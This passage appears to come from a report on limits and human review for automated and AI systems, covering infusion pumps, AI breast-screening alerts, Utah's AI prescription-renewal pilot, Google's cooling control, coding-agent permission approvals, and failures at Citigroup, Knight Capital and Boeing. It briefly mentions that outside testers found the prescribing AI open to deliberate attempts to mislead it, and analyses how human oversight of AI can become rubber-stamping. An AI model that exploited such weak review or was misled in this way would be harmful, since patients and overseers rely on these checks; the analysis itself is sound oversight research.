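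The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI output when the correction took extra work. A form that lets a reviewer approve a dose with one click but requires a written justification to reject it therefore biases the reviewer towards approval.

### How jurors judge a departure

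A reviewer may also worry about blame. If doctors expect to lose a lawsuit whenever they approve an unusual treatment that goes wrong, they have a reason to reject every departure from the reference, however good. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether potential jurors would judge doctors this way.

In one experiment, US adults read a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, and higher ratings meant less liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in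 *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples from the US and Germany. They included German physicians because courts there rely heavily on appointed medical experts instead of juries.

| AI advice | Care given | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults, 2023 (1,358) | German physicians, 2023–24 (248) |
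|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Once the AI had recommended the non-standard dose, returning to standard care did not clearly protect the doctor. The first US sample rated it about half a point less reasonable than following the AI. In the three later samples the difference was smaller and not statistically significant, and German adults rated standard care as slightly more reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the two decisions as equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points for the US adults, so a modest difference in either direction is still possible.

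The AI's advice changed how people judged the same treatment. In the first experiment, standard care scored 5.77 when the AI recommended it and 4.55 when the AI recommended something else. Non-standard care scored 5.09 when the AI recommended it and 3.87 when it did not, the same difference of 1.22. The later samples show the same pattern with smaller differences.

If a limit caps the system's advice at the usual dose, a doctor who believes that a particular patient needs more would be departing from both standard care and the AI, the combination that all four samples rated lowest. Without the cap, the system might have recommended the higher dose and given the doctor some protection from blame. The same protection would extend to a reviewer who approved a harmful departure without much thought.

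The experiments measured ratings of a single story, without opposing experts or jury deliberation. They didn't observe how doctors act when they fear being sued. The story also presented the AI as a routine part of the hospital's work and mentioned no safety alert. A doctor who overrode a warning that the dose was far outside the usual range might get much less sympathy.

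## Limits observed in deployed systems

In most of those experiments, researchers prepared the cases and knew the right answers. Records from working systems show how often a limit goes off in ordinary use and how people respond, but seldom whether they responded correctly. Four deployments are documented well enough to identify each part of the limit:

| System | Reference | What it compares | Threshold | Action |
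|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital infusion pumps | The hospital's drug library | The dose with the library's range, and a new rate with the current one | Soft and hard limits that each hospital chooses | Warn the nurse or block the dose |
| AI safety net in German breast screening | The AI's rating of the images | The AI's rating with the radiologist's verdict | A suspicion score that about 1.5% of examinations exceed | Ask the radiologist to look again |
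| Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah | The patient's existing prescription | The request with that prescription, and the patient's answers with medical guidelines | No change of drug or dose, and no published figure for medical complexity | Send the request to a doctor |
| Google's data-centre cooling | Conventional control rules | Proposed settings with the operators' limits | The operators' limits and a minimum level of confidence | Discard the setting or return to conventional control |

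### Infusion pumps

A nurse programs each dose on these pumps, without AI. The pumps' records are still useful here because nurses have been responding to the limits for years.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. Besides soft and hard limits, the pumps had an alert that appears when a nurse changes the rate of a running infusion by more than a set percentage in one step. The nurse can override the alert.

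| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Share overridden | Share of all reprogrammings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |
| All | 33.3 | 96.4% of those that allow it | 100% |

Souza and colleagues report alerts on about a third of infusions, but their figure is the number of alerts divided by the number of infusions, and one infusion can set off many alerts. In the newborn unit that Melton and colleagues studied, 17% of infusions with an alert had between 4 and 34 alerts. The share of infusions with an alert in Souza's data is therefore probably well below a third.

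Nurses changed the settings after about 136,000 of the 3.8 million alerts that they could override, or one in 28. Hard limits produced far fewer alerts but more than twice as many reprogrammings, partly because of how Souza and colleagues define a reprogramming, which they call a "good catch". They count every hard-limit alert as one because the nurse can't simply continue. However, a nurse can leave the drug library and run the infusion in *basic mode*, which has no dose limits. If the nurse then gave the same dose, the records would still show a good catch.

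Some hard stops are also false alarms. Melton and colleagues checked 20 of the 160 hard stops in their unit by hand and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses seem to have been filling the tubing before an infusion. They ran the pump at two to four times the dose to finish in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour.

An override rate of 96.4% could mean that nurses dismiss alerts out of habit, which can end badly, as when a Citigroup trader overrode a long list of warnings in 2022. It could also mean that most alerts concern doses the staff intended. Doctors often raise or lower a drug quickly to see how the patient responds, and each large step sets off an alert. In one month in the newborn unit, one patient accounted for 75% of all alerts, including all 415 for the opioid hydromorphone. The unit's usual range was probably a poor reference for that patient, so those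 overrides are weak evidence of how carefully the nurses were working.

The pump records can't show which of these explanations is right, because they don't record which doses were mistakes or what happened to the patients. They also include no comparison group. To learn whether the limits prevent harm, researchers would have to compare similar wards with and without them, or with looser and tighter ones. Souza and colleagues compared hospitals that used the drug library for at least 95% of infusions with hospitals that used it less, and the override rates were almost the same, at 96.3% and 96.9%. That comparison is about how often staff use the library, so it doesn't show whether the limits are any good. The data end in September 2020 and come from one type of pump, and all the authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

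### The way around a limit

Only 4% of the infusions in that study ran in basic mode, but the share was 13% in the newborn unit, where nurses explained that the library lacked many of the fluids they used. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third of 35,738 infusions ran in basic mode at a university hospital in Bogotá in 2023, the first year the hospital monitored its pumps this way.

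The hard limits blocked 5,589 attempts that year. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the highest attempt was 280, or 350 times the limit. For the sedative midazolam, the limit was 15 mg an hour, and somebody entered 200. These were very probably typing errors, and basic mode would not have blocked them because it has no limits.

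In the study by Narváez-Martínez and colleagues, three drugs (midazolam, fentanyl and noradrenaline) accounted for 76% of blocked attempts. The study didn't record what happened to patients, so the data don't support their claim that the system prevented 76% of potential adverse events involving excessive doses. To judge a limit by the attempts it blocks, a hospital also has to count the infusions that never reached the limit.

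### Testing a limit before using it

A hospital can test in advance which errors its limits will miss. The Helsinki newborn unit in the fentanyl example tested its limits of 1.1 times the highest usual dose with errors modelled on its own incident reports. Of 601 medication error reports over two years, 21 involved a wrong infusion rate. Kuitunen and colleagues could identify the cause in 11 of these, and the most common was a misplaced decimal point. In two other cases, staff gave one drug at the rate meant for another.

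The researchers programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, one of 1 kg and one of 3.5 kg:

| What they programmed | Tests | Tests with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The usual dose | 32 | 0 |
| Twice the intended rate | 32 | 12 |
| Five times the intended rate | 32 | 26 |
| Ten times the intended rate | 32 | 32 |
| The rate meant for another drug | 98 | 24 |

The limits gave no false alarms at usual doses, but they missed most doublings and three-quarters of the mix-ups. Tightening them would not have fixed this. To warn about a fentanyl dose doubled from 0.5 to 1 μg/kg/h, a pump would need a limit below 1, and it would then also warn about every baby correctly receiving 2. Mix-ups often produce a dose that is normal for the wrong drug, or one that is too low, and the team had set no lower limits.

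Improving the reference would solve more of the problem than adjusting the threshold. Kuitunen and colleagues suggest connecting the pumps to the hospital's electronic records, so that the prescription sets the rate automatically. The pump could then compare the dose with the one the doctor ordered for that baby. Other hospitals have had problems with this, such as pumps and prescriptions that use different units.

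### A second look in German breast screening

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's X-ray images. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior radiologist, and the group decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of an AI system used within this process. PRAIM covered 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

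In this system, the AI can trigger a review only after the radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious. Until then, its *safety net* stays hidden. If the AI's suspicion score is above the threshold, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist can accept or reject the suggestion.

The makers set the threshold on earlier screening data so that it would trigger for 1.5% of examinations, which fixes the amount of extra work and not the number of cancers missed. In use it triggered at exactly that rate. These are the figures for the women whose images at least one radiologist read with the AI software:

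| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Read with the AI software | 260,739 |
| Score above the threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because the radiologist had seen nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists found one cancer for every 11 alerts they saw, or about 9%. The sepsis alarms described earlier were right 4% to 14.5% of the time, although sepsis was much more common among those patients than breast cancer is among screened women. Examinations with an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for examinations that the AI had not classified either way. At 11 alerts per cancer, that is roughly 18 minutes of reading for each cancer found, not counting the recalls of women who turned out to be healthy.

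Eisemann and colleagues say that the programme would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This is probably true of many, but another radiologist also read each woman's images and may have found some of the cancers without the alert. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, but Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn this from two to three years of follow-up.

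### Choosing two thresholds

The system also has a lower threshold, below which it tags an examination as normal. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues chose both thresholds using records from a collection of 1.2 million past examinations. For each pair of thresholds they tried, they calculated the combined result if the AI decided the cases outside them and a radiologist decided the cases in between. They looked for the pair that found the most cancers without causing more false alarms than radiologists did alone.

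At two sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and raised more false alarms. Together, the AI and a radiologist found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1 percentage point more of the healthy women. A system that would be a poor replacement for people can therefore still be a useful check on them, provided that it intervenes only when its score is extreme.

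That calculation assumed that radiologists would accept every safety-net alert, but in PRAIM they accepted 48%. The past data also included only cancers that screening had found, so the calculation couldn't count cancers that both radiologists had missed, where a safety net is most needed.

### A comparison group that radiologists chose

Unlike the pump studies, PRAIM had a comparison group. After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were slightly less common with the AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 women compared with 38.3.

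Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for studying suspicious images. The group without AI therefore contained more women who were likely to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their planned analysis, giving more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, judging by the radiologists involved and the AI's tag.

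The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, an unadjusted increase of about 8%. The adjusted increase was more than twice as large, which makes sense if the radiologists steered difficult cases away from the AI. The result held up under several other methods of adjustment, though random assignment would have made adjustment unnecessary. Some authors also work for Vara, the company that makes the system.

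Much of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and doesn't always become dangerous. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. If many of the extra early cancers would never have caused illness, the alerts led some women into treatment they didn't need.

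The "normal" tags raise the opposite problem, because people may look less carefully when a system gives no alarm, as the experiment with British screening readers suggested. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each tagged examination and still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. This estimate includes only the cancers that somebody found, so follow-up will have to show how many the radiologists missed partly because of the tags.

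### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The state can suspend some of its rules for a company that wants to test AI, and it agreed not to enforce the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the limits. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite its title.

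The system may only renew a prescription that a clinician has written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. It compares the patient's prescription label with a national pharmacy database, and if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and sends complicated cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time.

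Review loosens in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of the first stage differ. *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, describes it as the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement itself specifies the first 250 patients processed through the system and does not mention classes. The permitted drugs cover at least nine classes, so the summary's version would mean at least 2,250 reviews. With only 250 patients and about 190 drugs, the doctors might see just one or two patients on each drug, and even fewer on the less common ones.

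Samples this small can't rule out rare harm. If none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual 95% standard. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two stages did, it could still be as high as about 0.24%, or 1 in 400. The agreement lists the measures the company must report, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the system must also show consistent safety before the second stage begins, so reaching 250 patients isn't enough by itself.

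### What the doctors agreed with

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state published after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the other 31% too cautious.

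For 1,000 requests, those percentages give:

| | Doctor content to renew | Doctor saw a reason for caution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI sent the request to a doctor | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI escalated about 75% of the cases in which the doctor saw a reason for caution, and 12% of the others. In the third stage, the 65 cases with a reason for caution that it didn't escalate would go straight to the pharmacy. Doctors checking 5% to 10% of renewals would see about three to six of them, after the patients had the drug. Missing information doesn't always lead to harm, so most of the 65 patients might have been fine, but the results don't show how many were.

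The agreement rate is also hard to interpret. The doctors judged each case from information that the AI had collected, so they couldn't easily notice a question it had failed to ask. There is no figure for how often two doctors would agree on the same requests. If they agreed 91% of the time, the AI would be doing as well as a colleague. A reviewer who rarely sees a bad recommendation may also approve too readily, as in the reviewer experiments. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) notes that the figures come from a limited number of cases and from doctors taking part in the programme.

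### When the existing prescription is the problem

The strictest part of Utah's limit forbids any change to the prescription, which protects patients only while the prescription remains right. A patient whose kidneys have weakened since the last visit may need a lower dose, and an exact renewal would then do harm without departing from the reference. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made this a large part of its objection, writing that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter in April 2026 and asked the state to suspend the programme. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

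In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded that the pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not laboratory results, blood pressure or a recent diagnosis. The office also acknowledged that this missing information matters most in managing long-term illness, which is what the system does. It nevertheless recommended encouraging patients to share their medical records rather than requiring them to. Many patients have no regular doctor, and the office argued that other renewal services, including pharmacists' emergency refills, also work without full records.

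For riskier drugs, the office proposed tighter limits:

- Flecainide and other drugs for irregular heartbeat would come off the list.
- Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding, falls in neurological function and planned surgery before each refill, and any "yes" would send them to a doctor.
- Patients on long-term prednisone would have to see a doctor by day 60 and then every three months.
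- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a recent blood test.

These proposals limit how long the reference can go without someone checking that it is still right. They also seem hard to reconcile with the memorandum's own claim that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no known serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed and rated none above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate attempts to mislead it. The state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

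In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. In October, Origo reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A doctor has therefore checked every recommendation in the record so far, so the record can't show how the system performs without that check, which is what the pilot is supposed to test.

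Utah has copied the staged design. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three new pilots, covering refills, exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, and acne treatment. The acne system, from Nolla Health, can issue new prescriptions, so it has no existing prescription to stay close to. It can prescribe only eight creams and gels, which limits the harm from any single mistake. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 patients weekly, and then at least 10% each month. A doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

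### Cooling a data centre

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced software that recommended settings for data centre cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to use them. In 2018 they announced that a newer version was controlling the equipment directly, without a person approving each action. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the one expected to use the least energy within its safety limits.

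The data centre's AI control software discarded any action with a low confidence estimate and checked the rest against a list of limits that the operators had written. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could exit AI control at any time, which returned the equipment to the conventional rules that had run it before.

This arrangement suits cooling better than it would suit medicine. Engineers know which temperatures endanger the servers and can set hard limits accordingly, and sensors show within minutes whether a setting is working. Operators can also return to the conventional rules, which already kept the building cool at higher cost, whereas a patient who reacts badly to a drug may not return to their earlier condition.

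Google deliberately confined the software to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, giving up some potential energy savings. Even so, the company reported that energy efficiency was 12% better than before when direct control began, and about 30% better after nine months. It compared each system with its own past performance, without a matched data centre under conventional control, so other changes over those months could account for some of the gain. Google did not publish how often the checks rejected an action or operators took over, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits often constrained the software or it rarely came near them.

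### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, often ask permission before they change a file or run a command, so the type of action triggers the review. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these permission requests.

The 93% approval rate is close to the override rate on infusion pumps, and it has the same two explanations. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests and users refuse 70. If exactly those 70 were harmful, the review worked perfectly. If 20 were harmful and users refused 7% of requests without looking, they would have stopped only one or two of the harmful ones. The approval rate is 93% in both cases. Telling them apart would take an independent judgement of the requests, or a test that mixes in harmful requests and counts how many of them users approve.

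Anthropic reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. However, the experienced group includes only people who liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

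## Cases where a limit failed

After an expensive or fatal failure, investigators can question staff and read internal emails, so they can often work out who saw a warning and why it made no difference. Pump logs and approval rates don't record what the person at the screen understood. Of the four failures described here, only the last, a dispute over a forecasting tool at a US health insurer, involves a learned system. The other three involved fixed rules or a typing error.

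### A mistyped order at Citigroup

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

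Citigroup's London subsidiary later paid £61.6 million in fines to two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority. Their *Final Notices* (2024) contain a minute-by-minute account.

The trader did check the size of the basket. One field normally multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price, but the price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

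Citigroup's order system gave a soft warning when an order for one stock exceeded $50 million or 30% of the stock's usual daily trading volume, or when a whole basket exceeded $100 million. It had hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares for one stock, but none for a whole basket. The average stock order in the basket the trader intended was worth about $166,000, so the $2 billion limit was roughly 12,000 times as large.

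The mistyped basket set off 711 warnings, including 65 hard blocks, all in one window that showed 18 lines at a time. The warning about the total value was at the bottom and showed no figure, because it relied on the same missing price data that had misled the trader. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings together, and chose to override them without scrolling down. A last confirmation box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

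| What happened to the orders | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after the warnings appeared. By then a broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

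The hard limits blocked the largest orders but, as with a capped fentanyl dose, let part of the mistake through. The remaining orders averaged about $670 million each. Dozens of hard blocks on one basket were strong evidence that the whole basket was wrong. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. That is 69 times the trade the London trader intended, but it would have stopped the mistaken trade, which was 111 times the limit. Citigroup added the same limit in London 11 days after the incident.

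Other people could have intervened. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large incoming orders but escalated none of them. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching newswires for the cause. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

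Some evidence suggests that traders were used to dismissing the warnings. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a similar warning window and sent a basket with the wrong price limits. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader explained that the window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit three months earlier had found that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft limits in this system were appropriate. The regulators don't give an override rate.

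Citigroup had also loosened one automatic control, which suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. The bank raised the percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review the new level until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

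The US broker Knight Capital used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The natural reference for such a system is the customer's order, and the router should stop once the exchanges have filled it. On 1 August 2012, the router kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

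The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the cause in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). A technician had copied new software to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares without retesting the old function. When the function was switched back on, it had no working count and kept sending orders.

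Knight had limits, but they were in the wrong places. It checked orders for mistakes before they reached the router, but didn't compare what left the router with what had entered it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but didn't pass this to the router. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where unmatched trades collected. The firm's unwanted positions reached more than 3,000 times that amount, but the limit wasn't automatically linked to the router, so exceeding it didn't stop any orders.

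Staff had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and the recipients generally didn't read them. Even a careful reader would have had to recognise the name of a function that had been out of use for nine years.

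Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up as the market opened, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. The eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute they spent looking. When losses grow this fast, a limit has to stop the system before a person reviews it.

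In one attempted repair, technicians made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old function active on those servers too. A deviation limit that falls back on earlier behaviour carries the same risk unless someone has kept the earlier version working.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under its rule on brokers' access to markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

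### A higher limit on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds, in conditions airline flights don't normally meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, test pilots found the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing then allowed MCAS to act at those speeds and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees.

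The reference was the original design of MCAS, which Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had begun to assess for safety, and the threshold was the maximum movement MCAS could command. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes how Boeing changed the threshold without a matching new review. Boeing's former chief project engineer told the committee that a change to MCAS would require updating the certification plans. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities, found that Boeing hadn't updated the plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension of MCAS to lower speeds.

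The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline of the 737 Max's certification. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the inspector general found that Boeing gave the FAA no documents detailing the increase in power. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

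Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because some people at the FAA knew about the change but the people responsible for the safety assessment didn't repeat it. After the first crash, an unfinished FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. A later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

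The certification process left much of the checking to Boeing. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 certification plans to the company. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a safety analysis that covered MCAS because it needed corrections, but also gave Boeing the authority to approve the corrected version.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. The plane had two sensors for the angle of its nose to the airflow, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In June 2016 a test pilot had trouble with repeated MCAS activations, and an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the plane badly out of balance. Boeing's experts decided that MCAS didn't need a redesign because pilots could handle the situation.

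Airline pilots were therefore the last people who could stop MCAS, and the plan depended on their reacting quickly. Boeing had observed that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, however, a pilot who took more than ten seconds found the result catastrophic. Boeing never gave that result to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to. On the morning in 2016 when managers approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee couldn't determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

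In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS activate more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight while the crew fought it, and all 189 people on board died. The Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 also followed a faulty reading and killed 157. Since MCAS could act repeatedly, the 2.5-degree limit on each movement didn't limit the total. For a US Air Force tanker, Boeing had built a more limited version that used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

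The committee's Republican members did not endorse its report. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, their senior member said the investigation began by concluding that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there". That is a reason for caution about the committee's judgements of motive, but the figures of 0.6 and 2.5 degrees come from Boeing's own documents.

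The same thing could happen with a learned system. If a hospital raised the cap on a dosing system's likelihood ratio from 2 to 8, the model and its code would stay the same, but a safety review based on the lower cap would no longer apply. Changes to the limit therefore have to trigger a human review, as well as outputs that exceed it.

### nH Predict and the one-per-cent target

The complaint over nH Predict is that managers made staff follow its predictions too closely. nH Predict is an AI program from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It forecasts the care that patients will need after a hospital stay, including the number of days in rehabilitation. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people.

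InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. Citing internal documents, STAT reported that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected.

If STAT's account is right, the forecast was the reference and 1% was the deviation limit, but the limit applied to the staff. On a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff couldn't have added a day and still met it unless the forecast was at least 100 days. If it applied to an average over many patients, shorter stays for others would have had to offset a longer stay for one. The staff were best placed to notice that a patient wasn't ready to leave, but the target gave them a reason not to act on it.

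Such a target would also hide the forecast's errors. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the tool forecasts 20 days for a group of patients who need 26. If staff end every stay at 20 days, the forecast will look perfect in the records. A later version trained on those records would learn that such patients stay for 20 days. The records would also include no similar patients who stayed longer, so they couldn't be used to estimate the effect of a longer stay. Low disagreement between staff and the tool would then reflect the target's influence on staff rather than the tool's accuracy.

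UnitedHealth disputes this account. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the company doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson called it a guide that helps inform providers, families and caregivers about the care a patient may need. The spokesperson also said that coverage depends on the official Medicare criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. This response doesn't rule out a target, since a tool with no formal role in decisions could still influence them if managers judged employees by how closely they followed it. Deciding between the accounts would require internal records of what managers told staff and how often staff departed from the forecast.

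The lawsuit, filed in 2023 by the families of two patients who had died, is partly about access to those records. According to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, a federal judge dismissed several claims in February 2025 but kept two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. In September 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to split the exchange of evidence into stages.

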